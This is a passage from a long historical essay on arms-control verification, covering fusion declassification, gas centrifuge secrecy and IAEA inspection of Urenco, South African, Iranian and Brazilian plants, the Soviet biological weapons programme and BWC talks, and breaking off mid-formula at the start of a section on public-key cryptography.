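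They got a clear signal in early July, and by 6 August they had 88 results. The plasma was hotter than 10 million degrees, as Artsimovich had said, and about 50% denser than the Soviet team had thought. The results appeared in *Nature* that November as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969). According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, Princeton decided at once to convert its main stellarator into a tokamak, and the rebuilt machine matched T-3 within six months of starting up. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also turned to tokamaks.

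The visit shows that a foreign team with its own instruments can settle a technical dispute inside a rival's once-secret institute, even during a tense period of the Cold War. The Kurchatov Institute had been at the centre of the Soviet bomb project, and Mike Forrest, one of the British team, remembered seeing a few pieces of sophisticated equipment that the team took to be military. The hosts evidently thought they could let visitors work on one machine without exposing much else, but they also badly wanted the visitors to succeed. An arms inspector usually has to look for something the host would rather hide, so Artsimovich's invitation is weak evidence of how a government would behave in that situation.

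Cooperation later grew into ITER, a tokamak meant to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat the plasma. Reagan and Gorbachev backed the idea of a joint project at their 1985 summit in Geneva. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. Construction in southern France is many years late, and research is due to start in 2034 under the schedule announced in 2024.

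### Did fusion open because it had little military value?

By 1956, the original reason for keeping fusion research secret had probably mostly disappeared. Cockcroft had wanted secrecy in case fusion machines turned out to be good sources of neutrons, but they had produced hardly any. Ordinary reactors were making all the plutonium the three governments could want, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already built hydrogen bombs without a fusion reactor. A working fusion reactor could still yield bomb material, but that prospect now seemed decades away instead of a few years, while the disadvantages of working alone were plain to everyone involved.

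The three programmes were also at about the same stage, so each government could expect to learn roughly as much as it gave away. In 1946, by contrast, one side had the bomb and the other did not. Declassification also only required governments to stop keeping their research secret. It did not limit that research, so nobody needed inspectors to check that the others were complying.

A comparison within fusion research supports the military explanation. At Geneva in 1958, the American delegation said that ideas about fusion power should never again be "born classified". A few years later, American weapons laboratories began to study a different method, in which lasers crush a small pellet of fuel. The physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb, and the government kept much of the work on pellet design secret until 1993. The scientists wanted the same kind of energy and had the example of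 the tokamak, but their results could have helped someone design a weapon.

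## The gas centrifuge: inspecting a technology that stays classified

Two years after opening up fusion research, the United States and Britain joined West Germany and the Netherlands in classifying gas centrifuge technology, which is used to enrich uranium. The countries that build the best centrifuges still classify their designs, yet the IAEA has inspected centrifuge plants for decades. The case is therefore a good test of whether inspectors can do their job without learning how a technology works.

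### How a centrifuge enriches uranium

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while a bomb usually needs about 90%.

An operator converts the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which turns to gas when warmed, and feeds it into a thin-walled cylinder that spins in a vacuum, its wall moving faster than sound. The spin pushes the heavier molecules outwards a little more than the lighter ones, so the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation along the cylinder increases the difference, and small scoops draw off a richer stream at one end and a poorer stream at the other. One machine achieves little, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands together in a cascade, in which each stage passes its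 richer gas forward and its poorer gas back.

The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. At a congressional briefing in August 1960, an American official explained that a cascade of 10,000 centrifuges could switch from one to the other by "changing the plumbing" (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). An operator could also keep the same piping and feed the product through again.

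Reactor fuel is also most of the way to bomb material. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment as separative work:

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln[(1 − x)/x]

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in them. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 units of work. An operator could instead start with 27 kg of 4% reactor fuel and stop when the waste was about as rich as natural uranium. Making that fuel would already have taken about 143 of the units, so only about a quarter of the work would remain.

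The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, which takes about 5,400 separative work units to produce. A large commercial plant can perform a million units a year, so it could in principle do the enrichment for a bomb in about two days, although converting the plant would take longer.

Centrifuge plants can also be small. A 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares them with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which pushed the gas through porous barriers. That plant covered 44 acres and could make enough material for about 20 bombs a year. About 2,500 modern centrifuges could match that output in a space the size of a school gymnasium. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that a plant making enough material for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million and run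 on a single diesel generator.

### How Zippe's design became public

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but gave up on them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. Scientists whom the Soviet Union had taken prisoner at the end of the war solved much of the problem. They included the German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, and their machine was short, light and fairly easy to run at high speed.

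Soviet secrecy about the gas centrifuge lasted only until 1956, when the Soviet Union let Zippe, one of its designers, go home. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, by Wood, Glaser and Kemp, reports that American intelligence agents intercepted him and eventually persuaded him to repeat his Soviet work at the University of Virginia. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that he had also begun working for Degussa, a German company, and that he patented the Soviet design after learning at a 1957 conference how far ahead it was.

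American officials could have restored some of that secrecy, but they let most of Zippe's Virginia work stay unclassified because it came under an agreement to exchange results with Degussa. They did classify his paper on linking centrifuges into a cascade. His final report, which appeared in July 1960, described how to build the machine, and copies reached several countries. The head of Iraq's centrifuge programme later said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. The United States classified the field soon after the report appeared, and Zippe returned to Germany because, as a foreigner, he could no longer work on it.

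### The secrecy agreement of 1960

By then American officials had become alarmed. In February 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission's research director told other agencies that some twenty countries could build a centrifuge plant large enough to supply about ten bombs a year. A study by Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, concluded that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. According to the study, even a country with little industry could produce bomb material in about eight years if a more advanced country helped.

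Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, wanted West Germany to classify its centrifuge research and control its exports. In 1954, when the Allies still had occupation powers, Washington had stopped a German firm from selling three centrifuges to Brazil, but the Brazilians bought them a few years later. Without those powers, Washington now had to persuade Bonn, and some officials on both sides thought secrecy would do harm. Karl Carstens of the German Foreign Ministry feared that classified research would look like work on a bomb, which West Germany had promised not to build. Arthur Hartman at the State Department expected the same suspicion, and thought German companies might see secrecy as a way for Washington to protect its monopoly on reactor fuel.

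An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in mid-July, the month Zippe's report came out. The Germans proved more willing than expected, but said that under their law they could not classify research that was open in Britain or the Netherlands. The British already classified theirs but doubted that secrecy would help much, because a country could probably make bomb material, if inefficiently, using what scientists had already published. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, thought the secret worth keeping was practical know-how, which was not in the published papers.

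The talks themselves were supposed to be secret, but in August a trade publication, *Nucleonics Week*, reported them accurately, and in October the story reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Newspaper readers around the world thus learned, because of an effort to hide the centrifuge, that it might be a cheap route to a bomb. West Germany classified its work anyway, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments never put their understanding in writing, and officials later called it a "gentlemen's agreement".

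John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted to Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but thought it "worth trying". A Commission study from about January 1967 supported keeping the controls but conceded that a country could make significant progress using only unclassified information.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands then agreed to pool their centrifuge secrets in a treaty signed in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1970), dates its entry into force to 19 July 1971. Their joint company, Urenco, would enrich uranium for power stations. A committee of the three governments would supervise the company, including its security rules and any transfer of the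 technology to others. The partners also agreed that Urenco would not make weapons-grade uranium. According to the campaign group WISE, the Germans put their pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons.

Urenco was a more durable form of exclusive access than the wartime atomic partnership. The three governments had published their treaty, so they could keep the designs secret without hiding the terms for sharing them. They could also admit others later. Agreements in 1990 and 2005 prepared the way for plants in the United States and France to use Urenco's machines, which customers generally receive as sealed "black boxes" they may run but not open.

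Sharing also exposed the technology to espionage in more places. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at an Amsterdam engineering firm that served the Dutch side of Urenco. In 1974, after India's nuclear test, he offered to help Pakistan's Prime Minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. That autumn he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German centrifuge documents for his Dutch colleagues, who needed them because the Netherlands and West Germany were pooling their work. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers.

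As Burr points out, Khan's organisation needed not only the designs but also a secret purchasing network to get the equipment for making working centrifuges. The suppliers were mostly Western firms, and export officials often failed to stop the sales because many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses. In the 1980s and 1990s Khan's network sold designs and components to Iran, and later to Libya and North Korea.

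It is less clear how much time the theft saved. Some historians think Khan's help gave Iran a head start, but Kemp argues that Iran would have done better with the short machine that Zippe had described publicly. Khan had mainly taken more advanced designs, which were harder to make. But Pakistan was enriching uranium within a few years of Khan's return, so the theft probably helped it a good deal.

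### What operators hid and what inspectors needed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and the Netherlands had to let the IAEA inspect their enrichment plants. The agency had no standard method for inspecting such plants. Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed agreement on a method for more than a decade. In 1980 the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to settle the matter. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, took part as the inspectorates.

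Operators did not want inspectors to see the rotors, bearings or assembly work, and they worried that even the outside of the machines could reveal too much. Anyone who counted the centrifuges and knew the plant's output could work out how well each one performed, and the pipes might show how the cascade was arranged. Secrecy protected the operators from commercial rivals, but it also helped to prevent proliferation. The IAEA recruits inspectors from all over the world, and one who learned to build a centrifuge could take the knowledge home, as Khan had.

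The simplest solution was to keep inspectors out of the cascade hall and let them apply the IAEA's usual accounting to the uranium that went in and came out. This would reveal the loss of a large amount of declared uranium. But an operator might bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it and take it out again without creating any discrepancy in the accounts. The operator might also rearrange part of the cascade to enrich beyond the declared level. If a plant with a capacity of a million units of separative work a year set aside 1% of its machines, it could make almost enough material for two bombs a year.

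Inspectors therefore needed to know whether the plant was making highly enriched uranium, but not how fast the rotors spun or what they were made of.

### Limited-frequency unannounced access

In 1983 the six countries agreed on a solution for plants with a capacity of up to a million units a year and a declared enrichment of 5% or less. Inspectors would do most of their work outside the cascade hall, where they would regularly weigh and sample the containers of uranium hexafluoride and check the inventory once a year.

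Inspectors could also ask to enter the cascade hall without warning, between 4 and 12 times a year, depending on the plant's size. The operator had to admit them within two hours and could use that time to cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors then walked an agreed route, looking for pipes, valves or withdrawal points that did not match the declared layout. They could also take samples and measure the radiation from the gas in the pipes. Instruments developed for this work could show only whether the enrichment was above a set limit, which gave inspectors the information they needed without revealing the exact figure. The INF Treaty's missile sensor later worked in much the same way.

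Two hours gave an operator time to cover a machine, but probably not to rebuild a cascade and remove the traces. The visits could still miss a short violation. Suppose inspectors arrive at random times and always notice any change present. With 12 visits a year, they have a 64% chance of catching a 30-day violation and a 97% chance of catching a 90-day one. With 4 visits, the chances fall to 29% and 68%.

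From the mid-1990s inspectors also wiped surfaces with cloths and sent the cloths to laboratories that could identify single particles of enriched uranium. In 2003 such samples from Iran contained highly enriched particles. Iran, which had claimed that it developed its centrifuges alone, then said the particles came from imported parts, and later analysis largely supported that explanation. The particles helped to expose Khan's network without any inspector needing to study a centrifuge design. In January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Iran's plant at Fordow and found two cascades connected in a way Iran had not declared.

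Unannounced access was much worse at detecting whether an operator was using undeclared uranium to make extra reactor-grade material, because the pipes would look normal and the gas would be no more enriched than declared. The operator could then send the extra material to a hidden plant, which would have only about a quarter of the enrichment work left to do.

The six countries were also friendly to one another and wanted to show that their plants were peaceful, so their agreement does not show that rivals would accept the same terms. Brazil offers somewhat better evidence. Its navy developed centrifuges in a secret programme that the government revealed in 1987. In 2004 Brazil hid the machines at its new plant behind panels and refused to let inspectors see them. After months of argument, the two sides agreed on a way to inspect the plant with the machines still mostly hidden. Brazil's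 earlier secrecy had not prevented inspection, though by then Brazil had replaced its military government with a civilian one and renounced nuclear weapons.

### Kemp's study

The Hexapartite approach could deal with declared plants, but an Oak Ridge chemist had warned in 1961 that the chances of finding a hidden centrifuge plant were "very poor". Such a plant would be small, use little electricity and hold little uranium. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials.

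Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had examined 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, according to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) instead counts 14 that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Australia's programme, for example, began in the 1960s with two engineers and had at most six researchers in its first three years.

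In Kemp's view, technology was a real barrier in the 1950s, but that barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering tools improved and countries became more capable of building the machine needed for a bomb, which had not changed. He concluded that secrecy and export controls could no longer prevent centrifuge programmes, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Many of the countries he studied, such as Italy and Sweden, learned to build centrifuges but never built a bomb.

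The study is strong evidence against relying on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that secrecy was always useless. Many programmes that had no foreign help in the usual sense could still read Zippe's report, and they might have taken much longer if American officials had classified it in 1960. The study also cannot easily include governments that considered a centrifuge programme but never started one because they expected it to be too hard.

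### Whether controls still buy time

Defenders of export controls usually claim only that they cause delay, and Kemp accepts much of this. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who is sympathetic to the study, notes that controls force a country to develop the machines itself and spend time fixing faults. They also make high-performance centrifuges harder to get. Kemp thinks controls can add to the difficulties of a state that is already bad at running research, as Libya was and Iraq may have been.

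Libya shows how valuable a delay can be. It bought designs and many parts from Khan's network but could not turn them into a working plant. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying more centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Libya agreed to give up the programme. If Libya could have made the parts itself, there would have been no shipment to intercept. But diplomacy and sanctions also influenced the decision, and a more competent government might have finished the plant before the negotiations began.

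Controls can also fail unnoticed. The German company H+H Metalform helped Iraq with its centrifuges. David Albright, who had worked with the IAEA in Iraq, told a Wilson Center audience that inspectors and export controls had both missed the programme, and that only the 1991 Gulf War exposed it.

### Finding undeclared centrifuges

The Additional Protocol gave inspectors a better chance of finding hidden centrifuges, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran went further by letting the IAEA monitor the workshops that made rotors. Inspectors could then estimate how many machines Iran had without learning everything about how they worked. A state that wanted a hidden plant would have had to make the parts in a hidden workshop as well.

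Iran stopped this monitoring in February 2021, after the United States had left the agreement. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had made, and reinstalling cameras in the workshops could not have filled the gap in the record. Monitoring weakened further after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By early September, IAEA (2025) reported, Iran had sent no accounts for any facility under safeguards since the attacks, and inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station. Even if inspectors returned to every declared enrichment plant, they could not rule out an undeclared plant built with centrifuges made during the years without monitoring.

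## Accounting for secret weapons programmes: South Africa and the Soviet Union

In Iran, the IAEA lost track of a few years of centrifuge production. In South Africa in the early 1990s, it had to reconstruct about fifteen years of uranium enrichment that no outsider had monitored, and it largely succeeded. At about the same time, British and American officials tried to find out what had become of a much larger Soviet programme for biological weapons. They gained access to some of the civilian laboratories but never to the main military ones.

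### South Africa's bombs

South Africa's Prime Minister announced in 1970 that the country was learning to enrich uranium, and said the purpose was peaceful. But in March 1971 a minister approved secret research on nuclear explosives, at first for use in mining, and by the end of the decade the aim was to build a bomb. A pilot plant near Pretoria began producing highly enriched uranium in January 1978.

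South Africa's small programme completed six bombs and had the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. All used the simplest design, the gun type, in which a propellant fires one piece of uranium into another. Waldo Stumpf (1995), of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million. The government planned to keep other countries unsure whether it had the bomb, and it never went further than that. If Soviet-backed forces had threatened its territory, it would have told the United States about the bombs in private, and if that had brought no help, it would have announced them publicly or tested one.

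F. W. de Klerk became President in September 1989 and soon decided to give up the bombs. The Cold War in southern Africa was ending, and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would help end the country's isolation. Stumpf chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, which began in July 1990. South Africa joined the treaty on 10 July 1991. The last of the weapons uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September, and ten days later the government signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

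South Africa did not mention the bombs for another eighteen months, until De Klerk told Parliament about them on 24 March 1993. Stumpf defended the delay by arguing that the treaty concerns what a state does after joining, and that the IAEA's members had asked only about existing material and facilities. He may be right about the law, but during that time the inspectors were checking a weapons programme that nobody had admitted to.

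### Checking that nothing was missing

Inspectors normally check that the material on a state's list is there. In September 1991 the IAEA's members also wanted to know whether South Africa's list was complete, which inspectors cannot establish by counting the listed material. South Africa promised access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. The inspectors wanted more, and according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they received the accounts of both enrichment plants, import figures, and data on the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors sampled the records at random and looked closely at periods when output had jumped or dropped.

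Their main test was a balance of uranium-235:

F·f = P·p + T·t + L

Feed (F), product (P) and waste (T) are again in kilograms, each multiplied by its fraction of uranium-235, and L is the amount lost in the plant. If the right side is too small, someone may have removed enriched uranium without recording it.

The waste made the uranium difficult to account for. According to Stumpf, more than 270 cylinders of waste held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched product did. The plant's managers thought the waste nearly worthless, so they had never mixed the contents evenly or analysed them accurately. At an assumed 0.4% uranium-235, the waste from producing each kilogram of 90% enriched uranium would weigh about 287 kg and contain 1.15 kg of uranium-235. If the true figure was 0.38%, the balance would be out by 57 grams, or about 6% of the uranium-235 in the product. Over enough product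 for seven bombs, the error would add up to nearly enough uranium-235 for half a bomb.

In 1992 the balances for both plants showed discrepancies. The inspectors went back four more times, and by September 1993 they had greatly reduced the discrepancy for the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material. They also calculated how much the plant could have produced, using thousands of records of its operation and shutdowns, and technical reports on the chemical losses peculiar to its process. This calculation was a valuable second test because it depended much less on the waste. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that South Africa's declaration was consistent with both the balance and the calculation.

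### What the inspectors saw before the disclosure

The inspectors were much worse at recognising what the sites had been for. In 1992, acting on information, they asked to see Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor and were told that the air force used it as a store and workshop. The IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had tested a nuclear explosive there.

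That was true, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for this purpose. It abandoned them in August 1977, after the superpowers noticed the preparations. In 1987 it inspected the shafts again and built an iron shed over one of them, which is almost certainly the building the inspectors visited.

The Atomic Energy Corporation was equally unhelpful about Building 5000, near its headquarters at Pelindaba. It called the building a general-purpose laboratory for reactor research, but Kelley's (2020) technical history of the weapons programme covers it. The corporation also mentioned an abandoned coastal site for a "research reactor", but did not say that the reactor could have made plutonium and tritium for more advanced bombs. The inspectors did not visit the site because nothing had been built there.

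South Africa misled the inspectors about its past but declared its uranium accurately. It could account for all the uranium without admitting that it had built bombs, because it had already returned the bombs' uranium to the declared stock as metal. If it had secretly kept one bomb, the inspectors would have had to detect the missing uranium in a balance whose errors may have been nearly as large as the amount in the bomb.

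### After the disclosure

Two of the inspectors happened to be at the Atomic Energy Corporation on the day de Klerk spoke, and they visited some of the weapons facilities the next day. The full team returned in April with nuclear weapons experts. They interviewed the people who had run the programme and compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with the bombs' log books. They also checked the records of every transfer of weapons uranium between the Corporation and Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs, and concluded that Armscor had returned all of it.

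By then South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents, finishing the day before the announcement. It had kept no record of how it took apart the experimental devices or its first device, which it had built for a demonstration test. Neither Armscor nor the Corporation had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experiments, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The Corporation refused to name the foreign suppliers of some of its uranium. The balance for the larger enrichment plant, which made fuel for power stations, still had an unexplained gap in September 1993.

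None of this is evidence of a hidden bomb. The destroyed drawings would have shown how South Africa designed its weapons, but the inspectors mostly needed to know how much uranium it had enriched, and those records had survived. The inspectors even recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and parts, and the archive records after three more months, since they could have helped someone else build a bomb. The destruction mainly affected historians, who have conflicting dates for the start of the weapons effort. The IAEA dates the decision to pursue weapons to 1974, Stumpf puts the official change of aim at about 1977, and an American intelligence report quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives 1973.

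In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, and its cause is disputed. According to the Nuclear Museum, it was probably a joint South African and Israeli test. Stumpf denied that South Africa was involved, and pointed out that the country's first device did not receive its uranium until that November. The timing is a good argument against a purely South African test, but it doesn't rule out South African help with another country's test.

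### The limits of good records

The United States has published much more about its own production than South Africa could. In 1996 the Department of Energy reported that the country had made or acquired 111.4 metric tons of plutonium between 1944 and September 1994. Its books and its stocks differed by 2.8 tons, a gap that the United States calls an "inventory difference" and the IAEA calls material unaccounted for.

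The 2.8-ton gap would equal 350 weapons at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg for a first bomb. An experienced weapons state needs less material per bomb. Campaign groups quoted in *Watchdogs* (2004) equated 765 kg with 150 weapons, or about 5 kg each. At that rate, the gap would equal about 560 weapons.

Plutonium sticks to pipes and goes out with waste, and early operators could only estimate how much their reactors had made, so the gap does not mean that anyone stole hundreds of bombs' worth. Better bookkeeping since then has not removed the uncertainty. A 1974 count at Hanford found 0.4 tons more plutonium in the waste than the plant had recorded as losses, and the Department of Energy could not tell from the site's records whether this was double counting or material nobody had tracked. Inside Defense reported that a later official update reduced the total gap to 2.4 tons. The Institute for Policy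 Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimates that the weapons plants had discarded 12.7 tons by 2009, against an official figure of 3.4 tons in 1996. Part of that increase came from officials reclassifying old residues as waste rather than from newly discovered plutonium.

The American gap is only 2.5% of the total. The same percentage error in South Africa would have equalled about a sixth of one bomb. Inspectors could therefore be fairly sure that South Africa had kept nothing, but they could not be as sure about the United States even if it opened every file. That uncertainty might be tolerable under a treaty that left each side a thousand weapons, but it would be a serious problem under one that abolished them. Russia has not published a comparable history of its own production.

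### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded a secret programme that violated it. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine organisation but did much of its work for the military. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and was working on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

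In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official story plausible. Two local pathologists had quietly kept tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city to interview families and map where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

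Outsiders could work out the cause of one accident thirteen years later without the official records, but not how much anthrax the laboratory had made.

Most of what the West learned about the wider programme came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he joined a Soviet tour of American sites in December 1991.

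The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat institutes, where their hosts denied everything. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin was more forthcoming. In April 1992 he banned further work on biological weapons. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party chief.

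### Why the visits stopped

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement on how to settle the remaining doubts. Experts could visit any non-military biological site at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Reciprocal visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had agreed on rules for protecting secrets.

British and American teams visited several more civilian sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994. In return the Russians visited sites in Britain and the United States, including a plant in Indiana then owned by the drug company Pfizer. The American government had built the plant during the Second World War to make biological weapons. The Russian team seems to have treated this history as a sign that the United States might still have something to hide. The American drug industry disliked the visits and became more opposed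 to any treaty that would bring more of them.

The three governments never agreed on rules for the military sites. Russia wanted equal access to British and American defence laboratories, including some overseas, and equal attention to those countries' past programmes. The visits ended in 1994, and the talks gradually stopped over the next few years. Western inspectors have still not entered the Russian Defence Ministry's main biological institutes. Since 2021 the State Department has stated in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The department has published little evidence for the claim, so outsiders cannot judge it well.

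Russia's request for reciprocity was reasonable, and mutual inspection had made the INF Treaty possible five years earlier. But INF inspectors were looking for one kind of missile at agreed sites. Biological inspectors would have had to work out what a whole laboratory was for, and even a defence laboratory developing vaccines or detectors has to work with dangerous germs. The Russian military could therefore demand access that it expected the Americans to refuse. It may also have believed that the Americans had a biological weapons programme, as Alibek once did, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two motives apart.

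### The protocol of 2001 and the talks in 2026

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant facilities, accepted occasional visits and allowed investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. In *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) note that other governments knew Washington was critical of the draft but that few expected it to reject the whole negotiation. The convention's review conference opened in November and adjourned on 7 December for almost a year. Pearson (2002) writes in *Return to Geneva* that the conference adjourned because its members could not agree on how to proceed.

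The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) summarises the main American objections to the protocol, which were that it would not catch cheats, would let them claim to be in compliance, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology firms and American defence laboratories. The objections that inspections would reveal both too little and too much reflect the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The worry about defence laboratories was real. That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, one of which had built a small germ plant from commercial parts to see how easily a terrorist could do it.

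The collapse in 2001 is a reason to doubt that Soviet deception is why the convention had no inspectors. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 and still refused visits, for much the same reasons that had kept Western teams out of Russian military sites. The Soviet record probably did some harm, through the drug industry's bad experience and by making American officials doubt that inspectors would find a determined cheat, although the industry had trade secrets to protect in any case.

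After 2001 the subject was deadlocked for two decades. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, with verification on the agenda. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. It met again in February and August 2026. By the end of August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or in private consultations. But the group works by consensus, and no state has to honour its agreement to any part unless every state accepts the whole text.

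On verification, the delegates have been negotiating mainly over what a further working group should discuss. The United States has questioned references to anything "legally-binding". Iran and Russia have objected to the report in recent sessions, and Russia still wants states to consider its proposal that they declare their military laboratories abroad. Export controls are also deeply contested, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group has one more week, from 7 to 11 December, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. If it succeeds, the convention will have new bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation and an agreed way to continue discussing verification, but still no inspectors.

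### Why the outcomes differed

A change of government explains less than one might expect. The National Party, which had built South Africa's bombs, was still in power when the IAEA completed its assessment in September 1993. Russia went through a much larger change, but many of the officers who had run the biological programme kept their posts. Yeltsin chose a general from the Soviet chemical weapons programme to oversee the biological programme's closure. Insiders also ran the South African dismantling, but they answered to a President who wanted the bombs gone and could make sure of it. It is doubtful that Yeltsin ever had that control over his generals.

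Kazakhstan inherited part of the same Soviet programme, including a plant at Stepnogorsk that could have produced anthrax by the ton in wartime. After it became independent in 1991, Kazakhstan wanted good relations with Washington and had no army that depended on the plant. In 1995 it let American officials in, and the United States later paid to dismantle the equipment. Access was therefore possible even after decades of Soviet concealment. The Russian sites still belonged to the military, whose resistance probably kept inspectors out.

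South Africa also had much more to gain from being believed. It wanted other countries to trade with it and supply its nuclear power station, and a declaration nobody trusted would have done little to achieve this. The Russian military could expect no similar reward. Britain and the United States wanted Yeltsin to stay in power and needed his help with the nuclear weapons left in Ukraine and elsewhere, so they did not press him very hard about biological weapons.

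Even if Russia had cooperated fully, its programme would have been harder to check than South Africa's. Uranium does not multiply, so what went into a plant must still be somewhere, and inspectors can compare old records with the material that still exists. Because bacteria grow, a laboratory can destroy a ton of anthrax but keep a vial and make another ton from it within months, and material accounting would not detect this. Access to the Russian military sites could have revealed whether large production lines were still there, but it could not have proved that nobody had kept a culture.

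Finally, South Africa accepted inspections without getting anything comparable in return, and its government had decided to disarm before they began. The case is therefore strong evidence that inspectors can verify a small secret nuclear programme after its owner has abandoned it, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when a government still wants its weapons. Such a government would have more reason to burn the production records as well as the drawings.

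## Cryptography: secret research overtaken by public research

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects military orders and diplomatic cables as well as bank payments and medical records. Unlike uranium or anthrax, an encryption method is purely information, so anyone who understands it can write it down and anyone with a computer can use it. Governments that wanted to control encryption had no material to count and few sites to inspect. They tried to keep the mathematics secret, and when that failed they restricted exports.

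### Two inventions of public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other securely. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing these keys was difficult for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed there was no alternative, until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a system in which the person receiving a call added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. An eavesdropper heard only the noise, although the callers had never shared a secret. Ellis saw that secure messages might be possible if the recipient took part in the encryption.

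In January 1970 he proved in an internal paper that such a method could exist. He thought his number theory too weak to find a practical one, so he left that to others. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, multiplies them to get N, and sends N openly. The sender turns the message into a number M and computes

C = M^N mod N

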